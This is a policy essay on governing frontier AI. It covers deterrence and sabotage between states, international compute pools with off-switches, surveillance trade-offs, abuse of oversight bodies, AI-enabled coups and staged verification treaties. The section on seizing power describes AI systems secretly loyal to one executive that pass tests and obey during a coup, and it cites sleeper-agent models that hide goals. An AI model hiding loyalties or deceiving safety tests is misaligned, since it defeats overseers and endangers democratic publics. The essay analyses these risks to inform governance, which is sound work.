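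Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is a serious weakness because automation increases gradually, so a state could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack. By the time AI researchers were clearly working without humans, superintelligence might be very close.

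Such a line would also be hard to monitor. Even METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, could not establish whether progress there had doubled, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

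Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect. Everyone recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, but AI research is ordinary business, so a company could cross a vague line without meaning to threaten anybody.

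They also think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state that needs inspections to see a project can't credibly threaten to attack it. The state could threaten something else, such as a rival's ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail and might lead to war.

MIRI itself suggests drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI. Inspectors and satellites can observe these much more easily, though the rule would also delay harmless uses of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Few companies currently have reason to build there, so such a ban would cause fairly little disruption now.

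### Can sabotage stop a project?

Frontier AI has obvious weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja note that its data centres are enormous and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. They also note that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the hardware supply would take time and money away from the AI race.

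But damage is often temporary. MIRI points out that developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training across many sites.

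A six-month delay achieves little if the saboteur wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, but it might cancel a rival's lead if the saboteur wants to keep the rival from pulling far ahead. The lead would remain if the rival sabotaged back equally well. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other while both kept making progress. None of the games the MIRI author had seen ended with sabotage halting AI development, though the sample is small.

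### Would both sides hold back?

A state may race even if it expects sabotage. Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage would make the state lose more than its programme.

Suppose that success would be worth *G*, stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and a failed attempt costs *C* in wasted money and wider damage. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is a bad bet when:

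*sC* > (1 − *s*)*G*

If *G* is 100 and sabotage works half the time, *C* must be more than 100. If sabotage works 90% of the time, *C* only has to be more than about 11. A weak saboteur would therefore have to threaten damage well beyond the AI project, which makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Mild sabotage shows that a rival is serious, and the need to protect data centres slows the race. If the state continues anyway, other governments learn that its intentions are probably hostile.

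The incentive to strike early is a more serious problem. If one side expects superintelligence to make its rival invulnerable, it has to attack before then, while the evidence is still poor. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM's communication and inspections would reduce it.

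*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when the prize, *V*, is worth:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a first strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is above about 122. With a 10% chance, the prize must be above 9,100. Submarines that can survive an attack keep the chance of success low, so waiting is safe. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser can't strike back, so waiting doesn't protect a state and fear of catastrophe doesn't restrain it.

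The model depends heavily on the assumption that the winner would completely dominate the loser. If the loser's nuclear weapons still worked, the winner would have to be more careful and the loser would have less reason to panic. Mazarr builds on this in his alternative to MAIM, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and hardening their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours making AI infrastructure more resilient over winning the race or slowing it. These strategies reduce the temptation to strike, but they leave nobody able to stop a reckless project that is about to lose control of its AI.

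The two approaches also conflict on security. MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable, and Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, says that people who want MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, which would also help thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and diplomatic consequences for anyone who steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. A better compromise would protect the weights as strongly as possible but leave the power supply and cooling easy to shut off.

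Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the overall argument, using China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. Even 39% is too low for a containing system to rely on MAIM as its main way of stopping a state.

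### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM by putting most of the world's frontier compute under an international organisation. Members would move their chips to a few monitored sites, where the organisation would develop advanced AI and check how people used it. The organisation's early structure would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put those industries in six countries under a common authority after the Second World War.

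If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Members would also have remote off-switches for the chips. About 30% of members could vote to use the switches, so a group of powerful states could not protect a dangerous project. In an extreme case, each state would keep the right to attack a site on its own, and the sites would be in remote places to limit deaths.

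This would fix some of MAIM's weaknesses. Members could watch frontier development directly instead of relying on spies. Any large cluster outside the approved sites would be a clear violation, and an off-switch could stop a project without a missile strike. But the organisation would still have to find hidden chips, and it could not switch off the chips of a state that never joined.

A host government could also seize a site and try to disable its switches. If there were only one site, the host would gain most of the world's frontier compute. With four equal sites in rival countries, it would gain a quarter, and the other three sites would together still have three times as much.

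The low voting threshold makes it easier to halt a safe project by mistake. Suppose there are ten members, any three can halt a project, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging a safe project to be dangerous. They would halt a safe project about 21% of the time. That is tolerable if the halt is short. The final safeguard, the right to attack alone, is much more dangerous because it brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of five well-armed states had only an independent 2% chance of wrongly attacking during a crisis, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%.

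The strategy is weakest before the organisation exists. The Coal and Steel Community took about 27 months to go from public proposal to working institutions. At its current growth rate, the best models' time horizon would increase about 180-fold in that time. The United States would also have to give up its lead.

To overcome this resistance, European states such as France and Britain would announce that they might intervene against dangerous AI development outside a common framework. They would keep the thresholds vague, and their responses could escalate from trade restrictions and cyberattacks to missile strikes. During this period, the world would have MAIM's problems with more countries making threats. The proposal's author is uncertain whether the approach would do more good than harm. Pooled compute and shared off-switches are worth developing even without this threat, since states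 could adopt them in a negotiated agreement.

### When enforcement is itself the dangerous step

Attacking another state's AI project can itself be a unilateral catastrophic action, even if the attacker sincerely wants to protect everyone.

The case for allowing sabotage or military force is that an agreement nobody will enforce may restrain only those who would have been careful anyway. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and safe can ignore sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing that the members of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

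Whether an attack reduces the danger depends on four probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the project really breaks the rules, *r* the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it continued, *s* the chance that the attack prevents this, and *w* the chance that the attack starts an equally bad war. An attack makes the world safer only if:

*qrs* > *w*

Suppose *r* is 20% and *s* is 50%. If two independent checks have confirmed the violation, *q* is 77%, and the attack reduces the overall risk only if the chance of such a war is below 7.7%. With a single check, *q* is 15% and the limit falls to 1.5%. Few leaders could honestly be confident that attacking a country with nuclear weapons would keep the chance of war below either limit.

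Attacking a data centre may also have little chance of lasting success. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme. A state whose data centre was attacked could likewise start a larger, secret AI project, which would be harder to find.

Joint authorisation can prevent one mistaken government from starting a war, because several states would have to confirm the violation from the raw evidence. The accused state would also get a last chance to admit inspectors. Joint authorisation works best against a weaker state that the United States and China both want to stop. If either of them is the violator, it will block the decision. Other states could then realistically respond only with economic pressure and the threat of leaving the agreement too, which may not be enough.

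### Building a dominant system first

A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless might try to build a superintelligent system first and use it to prevent others from building dangerous ones, perhaps by disabling their training runs. This plan requires no treaty, so it could work on states that reject every agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe further arguments its supporters make. Safe superintelligence could cure diseases and create great wealth, so it would be better to have it sooner. Researchers may also need powerful models to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would slow safety research too. If a rival is certain to race anyway, holding back may only let someone worse win.

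But the developer has to hurry to win, which makes it more likely to lose control of its own system. Suppose the world faces a 30% risk of catastrophe if the developer doesn't try. Its own attempt has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if that doesn't happen, it halves the danger from everyone else. The total risk is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32%

The attempt makes matters slightly worse, even without counting the chance that a frightened rival attacks. It would instead improve matters if the developer's own risk were only 10%, because the total risk would then be 23.5%. Every developer has a motive to believe that its own risk is that low. If several reason this way, the most overconfident is likely to try first, and each attempt gives the others a reason to speed up.

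Success would create another danger, because everyone else would have to trust the winner. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI dominance to destroy them. A public promise would not reassure rivals much if the winner could gain enormously by breaking it and nobody could punish it for doing so. Later leaders may also abandon the promise, and power may change the leaders who made it. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave, but they think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance.

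A rival is easier to reassure while it is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. The rival then sees a 12.5% risk of being destroyed. Measures that halve the last probability reduce that risk to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. A leading developer or state therefore has more to gain by offering limits and inspections while its lead is small than by promising to be generous after it has won.

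## Keeping the system from being abused

A system for containing AI dangers raises the same problem of trust as a dominant developer. A body that could shut down any data centre, read any company's research records and call on armies to enforce its decisions would be more powerful than the developers it supervised. If someone captured it, perhaps nobody could stop them. But limiting its powers enough to remove that danger would also leave it unable to stop a determined state or company.

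### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Bostrom argues that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, full protection would require policing that could intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and an institution that could make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake.

Milder measures fail if a technology lets one person destroy a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide, would use it whatever the punishment. Halving that number might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5–10%, because the remaining people could often still cause one.

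Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

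Nobody could build the system in the days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. The risk would be lower if several independent parties had to consent before the system could operate, and if officials saw only the information they needed. Starting the project carefully in calm times might also prevent people from rushing into a worse one during a panic.

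Bostrom's argument is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't conclude that the world should build the Panopticon, and he also gives reasons against these measures. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other state would be left to show that a better system was possible.

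### Comparing tyranny with catastrophe

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats totalitarianism and mass surveillance as enormous risks in their own right. In a discussion of the essay, its author accepts that Bostrom offers his argument as only one consideration among several, but still rejects it. History partly supports the critics, since governments have killed far more people than terrorists have and ran the largest biological weapons programmes. A system that disarmed individuals and strengthened states could leave the most dangerous actors in charge.

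*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first argument is weak if one such person in a million is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second matters more for AI, because a government that can slow a dangerous technology has less need to monitor everyone who might use it.

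Whether a strong system is worth building depends on how likely each danger is and whether people could recover from it. Suppose the system would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but add a 3% risk of tyranny. Suppose also that a recoverable harm is a quarter as bad as a permanent one. The table compares the harm removed with the harm added.

| | Tyranny is permanent | Tyranny eventually ends |
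|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is permanent | 5 against 3: build it | 5 against 0.75: build it |
| Civilisation recovers from the catastrophe | 1.25 against 3: don't build it | 1.25 against 0.75: build it |

If the original risk of catastrophe were 2% instead of 10%, the system would reduce it by only 1 percentage point. The system would then be worth building only if the catastrophe would be permanent and the tyranny temporary.

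AI could make tyranny harder to reverse. Past dictators grew old and depended on followers who could desert them. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI soldiers and officials reduced its yearly chance of falling to 0.5%, it would have a 78% chance of lasting 50 years.

Inspectors can still watch frontier developers' data centres instead of people's homes, so none of this justifies the Panopticon for AI at present. Bostrom concedes that domestic surveillance does little to reduce dangers from states and might even make wars between them more likely. The case for watching everybody would be stronger if dangerous weights spread or a few chips were enough to train a frontier model. Early, narrow controls on frontier developers are therefore partly a way to avoid much broader surveillance later.

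### How people could misuse the system

A government could exempt its own projects. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the earlier example of five developers, the chance of a harmful step is about 8% when all five are subject to a block that stops nine attempts in ten. Exempting one of them would raise it to about 21%.

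Checks on governments' use of AI are weak, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Contracts often bar companies from keeping data on how an agency uses their models, much of the work is secret, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to supervise it. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

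Leading companies could use the rules to shut out rivals, which is the worry behind Aidan Gomez's criticism of company coordination. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Rules can also shut out smaller companies without a conspiracy, because a $50 million safety assessment would take 0.1% of a $50 billion budget but a quarter of a $200 million one.

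David Sacks raised a similar objection to Amodei's September plan in a post quoted in Hendrix's *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (2026). Sacks supported companies that chose to slow down, but accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. He also claimed that METR was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, and objected to its evaluators policing competitors who weren't at the frontier.

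Sacks's last point is a good argument for exempting small developers until their models reach a dangerous level. The claim about METR would be easier to judge if every evaluator had to publish its funding and its staff's investments and previous employers. Companies can also capture rules by weakening them. At an event that Hendrix moderated, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned against letting checkbox certification replace real oversight.

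Inspectors could sell secrets or pass them to their own governments. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying, and the UN replaced the inspection commission that December. If 100 inspectors each had a 1% chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. With 20 inspectors, it would be 18%. But a smaller group would be easier to bribe or mislead, so limiting what each inspector can see is safer than relying on a few trusted people.

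### Seizing power with AI

The gravest abuse would be leaders using the AI they control to take over a country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could make this easier. AI workers could be loyal to one leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

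Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but obedient AI would not. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's policy article. Making AI follow its user's intentions doesn't solve this problem, since the user may be the person staging the coup.

Secret loyalties could spread even if nobody in the army supported the plot:

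1. A company's chief executive replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow only the chief executive's instructions.
2. These systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal to the chief executive.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to the systems that run military robots.
4. The robots pass the army's safety tests and obey the chief executive when the coup begins.

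Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But the full plot needs AI far more capable than that of 2025, and widespread use of autonomous weapons. The third danger, exclusive access, doesn't need robots. In another scenario, a head of state uses superhuman political advice to win elections, prosecute opponents and justify emergency powers. Coups and the gradual removal of democratic checks also happen without AI. Forethought's report on coups counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies.

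A containing system could make exclusive access worse. In the earlier example, merging five developers into one would cut the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 16%, but the merged project would have no rival able to notice or resist what its leaders did. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Restricting a dangerous model to trusted users creates a smaller version of the same problem. *The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected partners, already amounts to exclusive access. That seems overstated while many organisations take part and other companies have comparable models. The American government also gets some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought's policy article. A month's lead currently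 means a time horizon about a fifth longer, but it would mean one twice as long if time horizons came to double every month.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Each safeguard in the table addresses a particular kind of abuse. The times are rough estimates for a system whose staff are already trained and whose procedures are already written.

| Abuse | Safeguard | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
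| One office gathers too much power | Separate bodies collect evidence, decide and enforce | A few days per decision |
| A government exempts its own projects | The same limits and inspections apply to state projects, and cleared inspectors report to the legislature | Weeks to clear the inspectors, and little afterwards |
| Companies shape the rules to shut out rivals | The authority publishes its decisions and reasons | None if publication follows the decision |
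| Inspectors leak secrets | Each inspector sees only what a particular check requires | Hours or days when an alarm calls for more access |
| Officials stop a project for political reasons | The developer can appeal to a court while the stop remains in force | None for the stop, and about a week for the first hearing |
| Emergency powers become permanent | Powers expire unless the legislature renews them | None day to day, but a late vote could leave a gap |
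| Leaders turn AI on their opponents | Several people must approve the most dangerous uses, and several companies supply military AI | Minutes or hours per approval, and longer procurement |

The best models' time horizon would grow by about 30% during six one-week checks run one after another, but by under 5% if the checks ran at the same time. A temporary halt should therefore need few checks beforehand, while making the halt permanent or giving the authority new powers should need many.

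Published reasons and a right of appeal would have helped in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The authority can keep secret any evidence that could help attackers and still publish the rule it applied and the kind of evidence it relied on.

American surveillance law offers a precedent for acting first and going to court afterwards. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance of suspected spies or terrorists, as long as the government applies to a special court within seven days. But a court that hears only one side can become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the surveillance court rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, although officials also revised or withdrew some weak ones. In an AI case, the developer or a security-cleared lawyer acting for it should take part in the hearing.

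Expiry dates are also a limited safeguard, because legislators can extend the powers. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020. A better rule would require a public report on how officials had used a power, and a vote at least three months before it expired, so that legislators didn't have to choose between renewing a power that was being abused and suddenly losing the protection it provided.

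A government's own AI projects are the hardest to constrain because the government controls the police and state secrets. Forethought's policy article suggests keeping logs of government AI use as federal records, automatically reporting suspicious AI behaviour to courts or congressional committees, and letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. Legislators from an opposing party have more reason to read such reports. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so the next Congress may supervise the president's use of AI more closely.

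The article also supports training government AI to follow the law, which would partly replace the check that officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. But laws are often ambiguous, and the company that trained the AI could gain influence over which orders a government can carry out. An independent body should therefore approve the rules and test them. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow governments' adoption of AI, and favours safeguards that don't seriously weaken a democracy against foreign rivals.

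A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. In its report on coups, Forethought still expects the safeguards to help, because many leaders would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Removing a safeguard would also warn those people. The safeguards are a better defence against an opportunist than against someone who already controls the army.

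### Who should set the pace?

Even if nobody abuses the system, someone has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should bear it.

Companies could agree on a pace more quickly than anyone else because only a handful of people would need to consent. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that these people are not accountable to voters. The article quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right about this trade-off, but he was not elected to make it.

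A company agreement may not reassure outsiders either. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, in the magazine Noema, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others. They need verification and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators who are brought in by AI companies and judge them against the companies' own thresholds can't be that witness for a rival government.

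The comparison assumes that every government would prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests otherwise (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

Elected governments have a better claim to decide, and they can enforce their decisions. But they may not do what voters want on this issue. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The questions differed, and people who favour a slowdown may care more about other issues when they vote. The deeper objection is that the other 96% of the world's people have no say in American elections but would share the consequences of a catastrophe.

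An international body could represent them. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next UN Secretary-General critical because António Guterres is stepping down at an important moment for AI governance. But the United States and China can each veto a candidate for the post, so the UN is unlikely to restrain either country without its consent. A body strong enough to restrain them anyway would revive Bostrom's fear of a world government that nobody could replace. It would also be further from ordinary people than their national governments are.

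The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to ask the public directly. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes reaching a global assembly in three stages:

1. AI models consult people around the world and draft a statement within months of what they want AI to do and never do.
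2. Participants discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies debate the main issues, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The technology for the first stage largely exists. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. AI tools also helped sort responses from more than 100,000 people for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But collecting answers is easier than getting people to listen to one another, and Claude's users aren't a representative sample of humanity. Landemore acknowledges that AI models' answers are often more extreme than the public's views, and that the models could narrow the range of opinions they summarise. The companies whose pace is in question would also run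 the consultation.

Random selection fixes part of the sampling problem. An assembly of 150 people would measure public opinion to within about 8 percentage points, 95% of the time, if there were no bias in who accepted the invitation. It could reliably identify a 60% majority but not a 52% one. But in a global assembly of 1,000 people, only about 41 would be American. Congress seems unlikely to accept a binding limit from such a body, and Landemore's version would have only moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

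The most serious objection to an assembly is that it is slow and has no power of its own. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020, and the government then weakened or dropped many of its proposals. At the current rate, the best models' time horizon would grow about fivefold during a convention of that length. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary assemblies and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape democratic life. Parties, unions and campaign groups can keep pressing a government to act after an assembly's members have gone home.

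*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a way to avoid the delay. An assembly would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review how officials used those powers. Specialists would diagnose incidents, and officials would respond.

For example, an assembly could decide how much worse it is to approve a harmful step than to block a good one. That judgement would determine how many of the parties who jointly authorise a step must agree to it. An elected legislature could write this voting rule into law, and officials could then apply it to a new model within days.

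## Building the system in stages and testing it

Officials can apply a voting rule to a new model within days only if evaluators are already inside the company and somebody already has the power to stop its work. Some parts of a containment system take much longer to build than others. Anthropic let evaluators in about a month after promising to. Monitoring equipment that two rival states would both trust needs a year or two of engineering. Governments may not accept foreign inspectors in their largest data centres until something has badly frightened them.

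The slowest parts should start first, even if they will be used last. Suppose engineers need 18 months to develop verification equipment, negotiators need 12 months to agree on limits, and installation takes another 6. The limits take effect after 36 months if each group waits for the one before, but after 24 months if the engineers and negotiators work at the same time.

The United States prepared for a nuclear test ban in this way. In 1959, its Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Vela, which developed ways to detect distant nuclear explosions. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect.

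### What one country can do now

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote 23 recommendations in response to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by employees of frontier developers. It considers their fears about automated AI research plausible but uncertain. It therefore chose steps that target serious and irreversible harms and would be cheap or useful even if the fears prove wrong. It also tried to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

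| Area | Number of recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about automated research | 2 | A federal law on reporting incidents that involve internal models |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing centre |
| Risk guidelines | 1 | Thresholds at which developers would move staff and chips away from the riskiest research |
| Verification technology | 6 | A pilot data centre whose work outsiders can check |
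| Resilience | 2 | AI tools that find and repair flaws in widely used software |
| The American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint risk guidelines with China |

Most of these steps make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so. If automated research crossed a threshold, IFP proposes that the government encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety work, defences or serving customers. IFP does not think today's automation justifies this. But Anthropic says it has already met its own threshold for accelerated research, so the guidelines are needed soon.

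Verification has the greatest shortage of people. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. They also lack hardware, because a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to run a consortium that would lend researchers chips, award grants and prizes, and build the pilot data centre.

The recommendations on extending the American lead are harder to reconcile with the rest. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. It thinks tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones could extend the lead to over two years in the best case. American companies could then slow down for longer without falling behind. But a government that expects to win is less willing to sign an agreement, and Beijing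 may see the controls as proof that Washington only wants to win.

A compute advantage also wears off. IFP notes that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold rate the draft treaty cites. If so, a country with a hundredth of the compute could match today's best models in two years or less.

### From talks to binding limits

The United States and China can prepare to cooperate long before they trust each other. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a RAND contingency plan with five lines of effort for keeping cooperation possible, based on the premise that this serves American interests. Someone who expects no agreement soon can still accept that premise, because officials who already knew each other could act sooner if a crisis changed leaders' minds.

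Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends beginning with regular meetings between technical experts from both governments. The experts would exchange research and plans without requiring concessions from either side. The two sides would discuss limits on releasing models only after trust had grown, and would keep any talks on export controls separate.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. It calls such discussions "delicate but doable". They are delicate because knowing how to test for a capability can be close to knowing how to build it. The Center for American Progress urged officials to bring up the loss of control over AI at the September dialogue, although it did not expect a treaty.

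Regular contact between Washington and Beijing matters more than any one meeting. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that they should develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials also need something useful to say when they talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if agencies can't evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, support from leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". This is a good reason to expand CAISI before the diplomacy becomes serious.

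An appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes how talks could lead to binding limits. They offer its six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, start tracking chips and begin research on verification.
2. Each gives the other a confidential yearly account of its most consequential AI systems and the data centres it has. Each also gives notice of very large training runs.
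3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world puts these solutions into practice.

The stages have no dates. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and took another 24 years to reach a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile bases. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated researchers in 2027 is even roughly right, AI governance can't move that slowly, and the first three stages would have to overlap.

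The schedule for registering chips shows how much has to happen before the fourth stage. Authorities would find clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The first three deadlines are close to the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's limit on training: 1.2 days with 10,000 chips, 12 days with 1,000 and 117 days with 100.

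But a cluster of 100,000 chips would need less than three hours, so inspectors would have to be at the largest sites when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate all clusters of more than 1,000 chips before then.

### What a crisis could make possible

Some steps may stay out of reach until a disaster changes what governments will accept. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argue that rapid global progress may become possible only when inaction costs too much to ignore. They identify four barriers:

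- The United States and China put national advantage first. China, for instance, can't accept outside access to its companies' weights and training methods.
- International bodies lack technical staff and the power to enforce rules.
- Companies have far more money and information than the officials who oversee them. The $84 million proposed for CAISI is less than an hour and a half of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026.
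- Governments and their citizens disagree about basic facts and about which experts to believe.

Past crises have overcome such barriers, but not reliably. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and officials understood how bank failures spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, though poorer countries had little say in them.

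The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready.

COVID-19 killed far more people, over 7 million by the official count, but led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. A severe crisis is clearly not enough to bring about reform. Wilkinson and colleagues think reform is most likely when the harm is undeniable and hits all the major powers about equally, in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. But they chose only a few cases, so we can't tell from them how often a crisis leads to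 good rules.

The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 shows the value of having a text ready. Within five months, states adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and its drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

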